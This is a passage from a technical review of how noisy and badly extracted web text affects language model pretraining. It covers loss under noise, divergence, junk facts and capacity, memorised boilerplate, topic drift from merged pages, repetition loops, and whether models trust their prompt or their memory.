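| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 | 3.761 |

At 10,000 steps, 50% noise raises the loss by 0.191. A model trained for 20,000 steps with 50% noise is trained on as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps without noise, and its loss is only 0.029 higher. By this rough comparison, about 85% of the increase came from training on a smaller amount of clean text. The lower scores of models trained on WET files may have the same cause.

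Average loss may not reflect all the harm from noise. In billion-parameter models, 15% noise raised perplexity from 114 to 160 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Having 15% less clean text seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, the smaller models showed no change on LAMBADA at 10% noise, and their scores varied a lot between runs.

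The artificial sequences for pre-pre-training come from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. They are meaningless, but each token depends on earlier ones. After training on them first, the billion-parameter model matched the ordinary model's final loss with up to 49% fewer tokens of natural text. Sequences of independent random tokens gave almost no benefit, so the dependence between tokens seems to matter.

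Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the attention from noisy positions went to earlier noisy positions. During noisy training this share grew in ordinary models and shrank in the prepared ones, which suggests that the prepared models searched less for patterns in the noise. But pre-pre-training also lowered LAMBADA perplexity from 114 to 77 when there was no noise, so much of its benefit is not specific to noise.

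### Noise inside documents

The derivation requires that clean text and noise have different prefixes. Leaked boilerplate in the middle of a document breaks this condition, because the text before it is clean.

Suppose that 5% of recipes on the web have share buttons after the words "for twenty minutes." At that point λ is 5%, however long the prefix is. If clean recipes continue with "Stir" 40% of the time, the best prediction for "Stir" falls to 38%, and the loss on that token rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The next tokens are easier to predict, since "Share this" clearly begins a row of buttons. If such a break can occur only once every 20 tokens, the average loss on clean text rises by less than 0.003.

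This average can understate the effect on generated text. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would insert share buttons at 5% of such points. It would also have learned what tends to follow them, which may be the rest of the recipe or a different topic.

Noise scattered through a document is worse, because the next token could always be noise. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens between the words of clean documents to find out when noise makes training diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and doesn't recover. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds, and none of the runs on clean data diverged.

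In experiments with 55% noise, models with 540 million parameters diverged much more often when the noise came from five tokens than when it came from the full vocabulary of 200,000. It made little difference whether the five tokens were common or rare. Real noise often has a small vocabulary too. Hash codes, for example, contain only digits and a few letters.

With noise drawn from five tokens, none of the 540-million-parameter runs diverged at 30% noise and all of them did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at only 5% noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Ru and colleagues found little harm because the noise in Ru's study was of a narrow kind. The position of the noise probably also matters, since Ru and colleagues kept theirs apart from the clean text.

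The contamination model doesn't describe divergence, which is a failure of the training process. A known remedy, QK-layernorm, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. It rescales the internal vectors that a model compares when computing attention. Cleaning the data still gave the best results, because more noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in stable runs.

### Noise that looks like text

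Keyword stuffing and templated listings consist of ordinary words, so a prefix may not reveal them quickly. Suppose that 1% of pages are keyword-stuffed, and that the opening "Looking for an easy lentil soup recipe?" is 20 times as common on those pages as on others. The chance that a page with this opening is stuffed is

λ = (0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

A rare kind of bad text can strongly influence a model's predictions after phrases that are more common in that text than elsewhere. But if keyword-stuffed pages made up 1% of the training text and rarely contained cooking instructions, they would have almost no influence on predictions after "Rinse the lentils until the water runs clear".

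Guo and colleagues ran one of the few training experiments on natural noise. They measured the average loss of OpenLLaMA, an existing language model, on each of three million FineWeb documents, and treated the lowest-loss third as clean and the highest-loss third as noisy. The clean examples they print are ordinary articles. The noisy ones include a bank branch's address and codes followed by a credit advertisement, and a casino listing followed by unrelated boilerplate in several languages.

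Pre-pre-training lowered the loss on both subsets, and by more on the noisy one. This shows that it helps with more than random tokens, but not how much the boilerplate harmed the models. Dividing the documents by OpenLLaMA's loss is also imperfect, because a difficult technical page can have a high loss, while a cookie notice that the model has seen thousands of times would have a low one.

### Junk facts and storage capacity

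Unlike random tokens, a bank directory contains facts that a model can learn, so the model could use capacity to store branch codes that few users will ever ask about. The standard experiment on this problem is in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of knowledge each model stored. When the training data contained no junk, GPT-2-style models stored about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times.

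The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training text junk, using biographies of 100 million other invented people, too many for a model to learn much about any of them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training recovered much of that capacity. When each useful biography appeared 300 times, the models stored a third as many useful facts as a model trained without junk on 100 exposures, and with 1,000 exposures they came within a factor of 1.3 of it.

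Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. For web text, this suggests that a menu repeated on a million pages takes up little of the model's capacity, while a million different product codes could take up a lot. The repeated menu still uses up training tokens, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that because training ran longer to make room for the junk.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text from FineWeb-Edu. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies when 320,000 of them made up 25% or less of the training text, and recall improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, even showing each biography about 3,000 times didn't help.

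They explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its total loss the most. If the biographies are too small a share of the text, the model reduces its loss more by learning general patterns of web language. The threshold share falls as models grow, so larger models can learn from rarer material. FineWeb-Edu is well-written educational text, so even good text can keep a model from learning the biographies. Longer training may also have helped less than it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment because a model can keep learning useful patterns from real web text, and their junk contained almost none.

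### Marking where text came from

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a simple remedy, which was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. With 100 exposures, the token reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures it eliminated the loss.

The contamination model suggests why this works. Useful and junk biographies use the same sentences, and a language model can't use names to tell them apart until it has learned which names recur. The special token distinguishes them from the first position. The researchers didn't tell the models what the token meant, so the models must have learned from the data that it preceded facts worth storing.

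Later studies tried source labels on real web text:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text and removed the addresses near the end of training, so that the finished model would work without them. This sped up training by as much as 33%.
- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given full addresses matched an ordinary model's benchmark results with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference.
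- *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels of other kinds can help too. Detailed topic and format labels saved 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion, but coarser labels helped less, and combining useful labels brought no further gain.

These results make source labels look useful, but the studies measured training speed and benchmark scores, not how much junk a model stored. A web address also reveals a page's subject and style, which could help a model predict its text even in a corpus without junk.

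Labels can also have drawbacks. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. A model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

### Memorised boilerplate

Repeated boilerplate may take up little of a model's capacity, but models often learn it word for word. By 2021, researchers had found memorised licences and code in GPT-2's output (reviewed in Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*).

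Removing exact copies of boilerplate from the training data doesn't always stop a model from reproducing it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model that could complete many licences and other boilerplate verbatim. The researchers selected 1,000 memorised sequences, removed every exact copy and trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Near-copies probably remained in the data, and some boilerplate is so formulaic that a model can reconstruct it from similar examples.

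Two other model reports support this explanation. In tests of Apertus, a multilingual open model, passages with a small range of words overlapped more with the training text. *Apertus* (2025) often attributes this overlap to learning a template rather than memorising unique content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes English and French FineWeb pages whose boilerplate the model reproduced word for word before moving to a different topic from the original page. Its developers blame the lack of deduplication across the whole of FineWeb.

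Barmina and colleagues measured how often such text appears when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three open models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and searched each model's full training corpus for matches with its output. In a prefix attack, which gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 of every 10,000 outputs were such copies.

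With no prompt, the models usually reproduced about as much text as under the prefix attack, and Olmo 3 reproduced more. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates. The contamination model would predict something similar. When the prefix is empty, λ equals the share of document openings that are boilerplate, and adding an ordinary sentence to the prefix makes boilerplate much less likely. Olmo 3's web text had already been filtered for repeated passages, so the remaining copies may be short, differ slightly from one another, or come from other sources such as code.

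These passages take up very little of a model's capacity. With a vocabulary of 50,256 tokens, a 1,000-token licence contains at most about 15,600 bits of information. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of two bits per parameter, it would fill fewer than 8,000 of a model's billions of parameters.

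## What disjointed text teaches about coherence and topic drift

A model can have a low loss on clean text and still drift off topic when it writes several paragraphs. Merged pages are the most obvious possible cause, because their subject changes repeatedly and the model has to learn to predict all of the text, including those changes.

A text is coherent if its parts concern the same subject and the later parts follow from the earlier ones. Topic drift is a change of subject that the task doesn't call for, as when a soup recipe turns into a travel diary. A next-token predictor continues a recipe with more of the recipe because recipes in its training data usually continue that way, not because it has a separate rule for coherence. If the prompt is the first half of a blog's monthly archive, a new post about Lisbon is a good prediction after a recipe, but it is drift if the user wanted only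 the recipe.

### A simple model of topic changes

Suppose that each line of a text has one topic. At every new line the topic changes with probability h, and the new topic is a random draw from the whole web. The best prediction for a word w is then a mixture:

P(w) = (1 − h) · P(w | current topic) + h · P(w | any topic)

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a clean essay changes topic once every 1,000 lines, while a merged page of 20-line posts changes topic once every 20. The table shows the best predictions for two words after a line about soup, with frequencies given per million words.

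| Word | In soup recipes | On the web in general | Essay (h = 0.001) | Merged page (h = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simmer | 2,000 | 10 | 1,998 | 1,901 |
| tram | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

On the merged page, "simmer" becomes 5% less likely and "tram" more than five times as likely. Both changes are tiny in absolute terms, but their effect compounds over many lines. If h is the chance of leaving the topic at each line, the chance of staying on it for n lines is (1 − h)ⁿ. For 20 lines, this is 98% with the essay's h and 36% with the merged page's.

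The value of h also determines how useful distant text is. In the essay, there is a 95% chance that the topic hasn't changed in the last 50 lines. On the merged page, the chance is 8%, so a good predictor of merged pages relies mostly on recent lines.

### Cues that a page is merged

A model doesn't know h in advance and has to infer it from the text. Suppose that 2% of pages are merged, with h = 0.05, and that the rest have h = 0.001. Before any text, the expected value of h is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.002. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a cue such as "Older posts":

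P(merged | cue) / P(ordinary | cue) = [P(merged) / P(ordinary)] · [P(cue | merged) / P(cue | ordinary)]

If "Tags:" is five times as common on merged pages as on ordinary ones, and "Older posts" 40 times as common, the estimates change like this:

| Text so far | Chance that the page is merged | Expected h |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.002 |
| "Tags:" | 9% | 0.006 |
| "Tags:" and "Older posts" | 80% | 0.040 |
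| Thirty lines on one topic | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| One jump from soup to Lisbon | 51% | 0.026 |

The third row assumes the two cues are independent once the page type is known. These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate how often real models drift.

The last row suggests that drift could reinforce itself. A model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, so if it happens to jump from soup to Lisbon once, that jump is evidence of a merged page and makes further jumps more likely.

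### Inferring a hidden topic

This calculation resembles a well-known theory of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", for example, a model can work out that the next word should be a nationality. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that models acquire this ability from coherent documents. To predict a long document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can then apply the same inference to a list of examples. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) expresses the idea as a sum over hidden topics:

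P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, topic) · P(topic | context)

The calculation for merged pages has the same form, but the type of page replaces the topic. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab says that formatting can also provide evidence. Lines such as "Tags:" would be an example.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 artificial documents containing about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five hidden Markov models, random processes in which unseen states determine the tokens. Small transformers trained on these documents learned from examples in a prompt, and were more accurate with more or longer examples. The ability disappeared when the transitions between states were random, and when all the training documents came from a single process, which left nothing to infer.

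Random transitions are much more disorderly than a merged page, where each post is coherent. None of these tests had the hidden process change partway through a document, which would have been a closer match. But the theory does cover breaks in the prompt, since a list of unrelated people is itself disjointed. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a model can still find the right concept θ* if, for every rival θ,

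Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side measures how well one example distinguishes the right concept from the rival, summed over the example's tokens. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples increase the left side but not the right, so coherent stretches can outweigh the breaks between them.

### The argument that merged pages cause drift

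The argument has five steps:

1. Training data contain merged pages.
2. On these pages the subject changes often, with no end-of-document marker.
3. To predict the pages well, a model has to expect such changes.
4. The model carries some of this expectation over to prompts that don't look like merged pages.
5. When the model writes, it acts on the expectation and changes the subject.

The first two steps are safe to assume, although nobody has a reliable count of merged pages. The third follows from the training loss. The fifth depends on how the software turns probabilities into text. If it samples at random, unlikely changes of subject will sometimes occur, but if it always picks the most likely token, a change with a probability of 5% will rarely appear. Developers also train chatbots further on conversations, which could suppress these changes of subject.

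The main objection to the fourth step is that a model can learn to change the subject only where the text looks messy. In the table above, 30 lines on one topic reduce the expected h to 0.001, almost the same as in the clean essay. The same reasoning applies in the contamination model, where noise does little harm if the preceding text distinguishes it from clean text. TildeOpen's changes of topic after memorised boilerplate fit this pattern.

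The objection is weaker for short prompts, which contain little evidence either way, and for archives of well-written posts, where the first post looks like any other until it ends. A model could learn from such archives to finish a recipe properly and then start an unrelated post. That is still drift if the user wanted a longer recipe, but it is milder than a change of topic in the middle of a paragraph.

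Cleaning could weaken the objection further. If an extractor removes "Tags:" and "Older posts" from a merged page but leaves the posts joined, it removes the cues that a language model could use to associate abrupt topic changes with that kind of page. A model trained on the cleaner-looking text might then learn to change topic abruptly in other kinds of text too. This is only an inference from the simple model, but it is a reason to split merged pages as well as remove their menus.

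To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same blog posts, one with the archives intact and one with each post as a separate document. They would then have both models continue clean and messy openings and count the changes of subject. The closest experiments are on packing, which also puts unrelated documents one after another.

### What packing experiments found

In 2024, Zhao, Qu and colleagues, in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. They varied only how they filled the training windows and whether the model could attend to earlier documents in the same window. These are the results for windows of 8,192 tokens:

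| Earlier text in the window | Perplexity | In-context learning | Reading and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.07 | 62.4% | 29.6% |
| Random documents from the same source | 8.85 | 66.0% | 30.0% |
| Similar documents | 8.29 | 69.5% | 32.7% |
| None, because of masking | 8.08 | 71.2% | 33.2% |

The paper prints 34.54% for similar documents in the last column, but its six individual scores average 32.7%.

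The researchers measured perplexity on one document at a time, so the models trained with random documents did worse even when nothing unrelated preceded the text. This partly supports the fourth step, since a habit learned from disjointed windows could be harming predictions on clean ones. But the models may simply have learned less from each training token because unrelated text interfered with training. Perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true of a model that stays on topic when it writes.

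Zhao and colleagues also joined two unrelated documents with an end-of-document marker between them and measured how much of the attention from the second document's tokens went to the first, which was 256 tokens long. For models trained without masking, the share was still 45–52% at the 256th token of the second document. Attention spread evenly over all preceding tokens would give about 50% at that point, since half of them belong to the first document.

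This result counts somewhat against the objection. The models did not learn to ignore the text before the marker, even though the marker is the clearest possible sign that the subject has changed. However, a model can attend to a token that has little effect on its prediction. The finding also concerns failing to drop an old subject, which is a different problem from drifting away from the current one.

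A second version of the test replaced the marker with a plain line break, which makes it closer to a merged page. The model trained with masking gave the least attention to the unrelated document, and the model trained on similar documents gave the second least. Masking helped even without a marked border, which is encouraging because a user's prompt rarely contains one.

### Masking and truncated documents

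Packing also cuts documents in two at the edges of training windows. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, separated this problem from the effect of unrelated text. They trained models with 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in three ways:

| Method | Perplexity | Context following | Summarisation (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packing | 9.64 | 40.6% | 12.16 |
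| Ordinary packing with masking | 9.53 | 42.4% | 11.79 |
| Fewer cuts, with masking | 9.53 | 46.3% | 13.14 |

The context-following tests require a model to follow the prompt when it conflicts with what the model has learned. Masking raised the score on these tests by 1.8 points but slightly lowered the summarisation score. The drop may be due to chance, as the results don't include a measure of variation between runs. Avoiding unnecessary cuts improved both scores more than masking did, with no further change in perplexity.

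The summaries are also some of the little evidence here on longer generated text. When Ding and colleagues asked for three-sentence summaries of news articles, the model trained with ordinary packing wrote 4.89 sentences on average, while the one trained with fewer cuts and masking wrote 3.13. In a similar comparison for program code, the share of programs that used an undefined name fell from 5.1% to 2.4% on one test and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. An undefined name is a kind of incoherence, since it refers to something the earlier text never introduced. These comparisons changed the cuts and the masking together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

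The researchers also analysed a toy process that shows why a missing opening matters. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a title that announces one of two subjects. Every later token matches it with probability p. Take p = 0.9. A model trained on complete sequences predicts a 90% chance that the second token will match the first. A model trained on sequences without their first token has learned that the opening is just another imperfect clue. When it receives a complete sequence, it predicts a match with a probability of only

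0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

because two later tokens agree if both match the missing title or both differ from it. Its expected loss on that token is about 8% higher. The difference shrinks as more tokens arrive, since the subject becomes clear anyway.

Web pages can lose their openings in other ways. For example, C4's punctuation rule deletes most titles. If the toy process is a fair guide, a model trained on such pages might rely too little on a title, at least until the text has made the subject clear.

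### Joining related documents

If unrelated text distracts a model, related text might help it. Shi, Min and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Pretraining* (2023), using 306 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They represented the first 512 tokens of each document as a list of numbers, found the ten documents most similar to it, and ordered the documents to keep similar ones together as far as possible. The windows were 8,192 tokens long, and the largest models had seven billion parameters.

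Compared with random order, the new order raised the average in-context learning score from 66.0% to 71.3% and reading comprehension from 37.6% to 43.2%. Scores also rose from 39.6% to 45.8% on NQ-Swap and from 48.4% to 56.2% on MemoTrap, which both test whether a model follows the context over remembered facts. Answers from memory did not improve, so the gains seem to come from how the models used earlier text.

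Shi and colleagues had to remove near-copies to get this result. In a test with smaller models, leaving them in raised perplexity from 7.3 to 8.3, slightly worse than random order. They suggest that a model with two copies of a document in its window may just learn to copy the first. Some merged pages carry the same risk, such as a blog's home page that shows a post's opening under both "Latest" and "Popular".

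Shi and colleagues found that attending to related documents helped, while Zhao and colleagues got better results in most tests by masking other documents completely. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both were right, but about different data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times. With ordinary web pages alone, masking gave a lower loss, as in the earlier work.

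The researchers then had a language model rephrase each page several times. When they shuffled the rephrased versions among unrelated documents, masking made no clear difference. When they placed all versions of a page together in a "megadoc" and allowed attention between them, the loss fell further. At 32 versions per page, shuffled rephrasing had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much real text, and megadocs raised this to 1.64 times. The gain also appeared on the shorter half of the test documents, which had at most 621 tokens each.

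Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect in earlier trials with natural text, using groups of related news articles and web pages in crawl order. Allowing attention across documents helped a lot there, but only when training repeated the data. The models and datasets were tiny by current standards, and a developer with trillions of fresh tokens may not see the same benefit.

The type of merged page therefore matters. A tag page with twelve soup recipes resembles a context window of related documents and might even teach a model to compare them, while a monthly archive with posts on soup, Lisbon and knives resembles randomly packed documents. Splitting every merged page would remove the useful connections along with the distracting ones.

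### Why packing is only a partial stand-in

Packing normally puts a marker between documents, so a model can learn to change the subject only after a marker. The software usually stops generating text when a marker appears, so users may never see a habit learned from packing. On a merged page, the subject changes after an ordinary heading or line break, which can also occur in the middle of an answer. In this respect, packing experiments may understate the risk of topic drift from merged pages.

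In other respects, studies of random packing probably overstate the effect of merged pages. Random packing affects almost every training window, whereas merged pages make up an unknown and perhaps small share of documents. The posts on a merged page also usually share an author and a site, so the text before a break is more useful for predicting what follows than a random document would be.

Masking is also easier with packing because the document boundaries are already known. On a merged page, someone would first have to find the boundaries, ideally from the HTML before an extractor flattens it into text.

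### Repeated text and loops

Always choosing the most likely token makes rare changes of subject less likely, but it encourages the opposite failure, in which a model repeats the same words over and over. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced these loops to repetition in the training data. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-token sequences in a text that repeat earlier ones:

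rep-2 = 1 − (number of different pairs) / (number of pairs)

The keyword-stuffing example about an "easy lentil soup recipe" has 46 adjacent word pairs, of which 33 are different, so its rep-2 is 28%. The instructions in the real recipe repeat no word pairs, so their rep-2 is 0%.

The researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

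Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also changed the training. They randomly blocked the model's attention to repeated phrases, a method they call repetition dropout. On a dataset of Wikipedia articles, this reduced the rep-2 of the output from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% for human text. Blocking the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38.33%. Learning from repetition therefore seems to be a cause of loops, at least with this way of choosing tokens.

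The improvement came with a rise in perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. About a quarter of the repeated word pairs in a sample were tied to the subject, such as a general's rank in an article about uniforms. Blocking the earlier occurrences made these words noticeably harder to predict. Repetition therefore helps a model stay on its subject, and removing all of it would probably harm coherence.

Most of that repetition came from good writing, so the experiment doesn't show how much keyword stuffing contributes. Stuffed pages are far more repetitive than ordinary prose, but filters such as Gopher's remove many of the worst. The objection about messy text also applies here. A model trained only on the most repetitive sixth of a dataset has no cleaner text to learn from, while a model trained on the whole web can learn that stuffing mostly follows stuffing. A stronger test would add a small, known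 amount of keyword-stuffed text to a clean corpus and measure loops after ordinary prompts.

Model size and later training also affect repetition. In one family of models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, remaining high even in the largest model, with 66 billion. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on instructions and answers with little repetition, its rep-2 fell from 47.79% to 15.08%. Further training on a more repetitive set raised it to 54.10%. In a well-behaved chatbot, further training may therefore be masking patterns that the base model, the version before that training, learned from web text.

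### What models write without a topic

A model given an empty prompt has no evidence about the subject, so its first words should reflect its general expectations about documents. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave several families of models minimal prompts that suggested no topic. The output covered many subjects, but each family clearly produced some more often than others. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent category was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek often produced religious content, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions.

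The output also often degenerated into repeated phrases, with patterns specific to each model family, so loops are not limited to GPT-2. But Kwon and Zou did not vary the training data, so their results can't show whether the loops come from keyword-stuffed pages or any other kind of page.

The preferred topics are also hard to trace to web text. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS further for reasoning before releasing it, which could explain much of its tendency to write about programming and mathematics. Barmina and colleagues found that models given no prompt often reproduce duplicated licences and templates. This finding is more directly related to training text, but it concerns memorised passages, not changes of subject.

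Neither study compared clean prompts with messy ones. Someone could do this by giving an existing base model the lentil soup recipe, once unchanged and once with "Tags:" and "Older posts" beneath it. If the model left the subject much sooner in the second case, that would support the view that models drift only when the text is messy. If it often drifted from the clean recipe too, that would be evidence against this view, but it wouldn't show that merged pages were the cause.

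## What unreliable text teaches about trusting the context

A model can stay on topic and still repeat a false statement from its prompt. If a recipe page in the prompt says that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, the model can use in-context knowledge (the facts in its prompt) or parametric knowledge (the facts it can recall from its weights). Its training text influences which one it uses, because copying from earlier lines improves its predictions on some text and worsens them on other text.

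### When memory is the better bet

Suppose that the context is right with probability 1 − p and the model's memory is right with probability q. If they disagree and the model has nothing else to go on, trusting memory pays when

q > 1 − p

If 1% of the statements in the context are wrong, memory has to be right more than 99% of the time.

The disagreement is itself evidence, but it doesn't change the rule as long as the two sources make their mistakes independently. The odds that memory is right and the context wrong, rather than the reverse, are

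q · p / [(1 − q) · (1 − p)]

and they exceed 1 exactly when q exceeds 1 − p. With p = 1%, they work out like this:

| Memory is right (q) | Odds, memory to context | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 99 | Context |
| 90% | 1 to 11 | Context |
| 99% | 1 to 1 | Either |
| 99.9% | 10 to 1 | Memory |

A low error rate in the context therefore matters only for facts the model knows extremely well. For less familiar facts, it should keep copying, even from pages that are sometimes wrong. This relies on the strong assumption that errors in the model's memory are independent of errors in its context. If a model learned a false date from many copies of a page that also appears in its context, its memory and context will both have the wrong date.

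### Contradictory biographies

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the megadoc experiments) tested how training text sets this balance in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and wrote five differently worded training paragraphs about each person. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on up to about a billion tokens of this text.

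Every 100 steps, they measured three things on a sample of 200 people:

- Recall: the model completes a sentence about a person from its training text, with no other text in the prompt.
- Context use: the model answers about a person it has never seen, with that person's paragraph in the prompt beside paragraphs about two other strangers.
- Conflict: the model answers about a person it knows, but the prompt contains a paragraph with altered facts. The researchers count how often it gives the remembered value and how often the altered one.

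One experiment compared two kinds of training document. In the Single corpus, each document held one paragraph about one person. In the Repeated corpus, each held two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. In a Repeated document, the model has to recall a person's birth city from memory at the first mention but can copy it at the second. Mixing three people prevents the model from copying the nearest city without checking whose it is.

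Models trained on the Single corpus learned only to recall. Models trained on the Repeated corpus learned to use the context first and then to recall, but when the two conflicted, they consistently followed the context, even for people whose details they could recall almost perfectly.

The researchers then introduced contradictions by replacing 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in a document's leading paragraph with random ones, while leaving the later paragraph correct. At 1%, the model still followed the context early in training, but gradually came to rely on memory instead as its recall improved. At higher rates, this shift happened earlier.

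The simple rule predicts this. By the end of training, the model gave the correct value for a known person an average probability of 0.998 without contradictions and 0.997 with 1% of them. Its memory was therefore slightly less reliable than the context without contradictions, which was always right, but more reliable than the context with them, which was right 99% of the time.

The rule doesn't predict how the model handled people who weren't in its training text. It had no memorised facts about them, so it should have kept using the context, but it became worse at this too. Its attention shifted from the answer in the context to the person's name in the question, as if it were retrieving a memorised fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model gradually lost this ability because it rarely needed it after memorising everyone in its training text.

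In that corpus, every person appeared about equally often. On the web, a few people appear constantly and most hardly at all. To imitate this, the researchers made each person's frequency proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank. The most common 5% of people then supply about three-quarters of all mentions. Context use at the end of training was much better:

| Contradictions | Even frequencies | Skewed frequencies |
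|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Because the model kept encountering people it hadn't memorised, the context remained useful. The model also came to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people and on the context for the rarest 5%.

Skewed frequencies alone did not make a model favor its memory over the context; the training text also had to contain contradictions. When the context conflicted with remembered facts about people who appeared often in training, the model trained without contradictions gave the remembered value 19.5% of the time, against 97.0% for the model trained with 1% contradictions. But when the researchers switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying, the first model gave the remembered value 88.0% of the time, so it had learned the facts but also learned to override them with the context.

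The amount of skew also matters. With a milder skew, models used the context less as training went on, and with a much stronger one, recall never developed because most people appeared too rarely. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related trade-off in theory, where additional rare cases in the training data help a model work out which task a prompt calls for but hurt the model when training data are limited.

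### Real models and later training

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by testing checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and Olmo-7B (2024). They asked for the capitals of real countries, of 100 invented countries described in the prompt, and of real countries for which the prompt gave the wrong capital. Both Pythia and Olmo learned to use the context before they could reliably recall capitals. When the prompt contradicted what they had memorized, both relied less on the context and more on memory as training went on. The largest Pythia models ended up relying on memory the most.

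This result is consistent with the biography experiments, but it can't show that contradictions caused the change, because nobody varied the training text of these models. Memory for capitals also improves with training, and that alone might explain the change. The researchers call this part of the evidence correlational.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, then reversed the preference:

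| Answer in a conflict | Pythia-6.9B before | Pythia-6.9B after | Olmo-7B before | Olmo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 86.8% | 18.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| From the context | 5.3% | 77.7% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

In the invented world, 500 more training steps on text about 1,000 people could shift a model toward relying on either the context or its memory. Clean text made a model that had seen contradictions rely more on the context, and contradictory text made a model that relied on the context turn more to its memory, especially where it was confident. Whatever a model learns from web text about trusting the context, a developer can apparently change it later with little extra training.

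### From biographies to web crawls

It is tempting to conclude that badly extracted pages make models distrust their context. That takes five further assumptions, and they are not equally safe:

1. Web documents state the same fact more than once. Many clearly do. An encyclopedia article often gives a birth date in its opening sentence and again in a summary box.
2. They also contradict themselves about as often as the biographies did. No one seems to have measured this. The nearest figure comes from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), which checked 700 facts and confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3%, conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. Those conflicts can be between articles, whereas the biographies contradicted themselves within a document.
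3. Extraction errors add noticeably to the contradictions. Most leaked boilerplate can't, because "Home Recipes About" makes no claim that a recipe could contradict.
4. The model can't tell where contradictions are likely. In the biographies, false values sat in the same sentences as true ones. A broken page often looks broken.
5. The lesson survives in a model trained on trillions of tokens and then tuned. The instruction-tuning results count against this.

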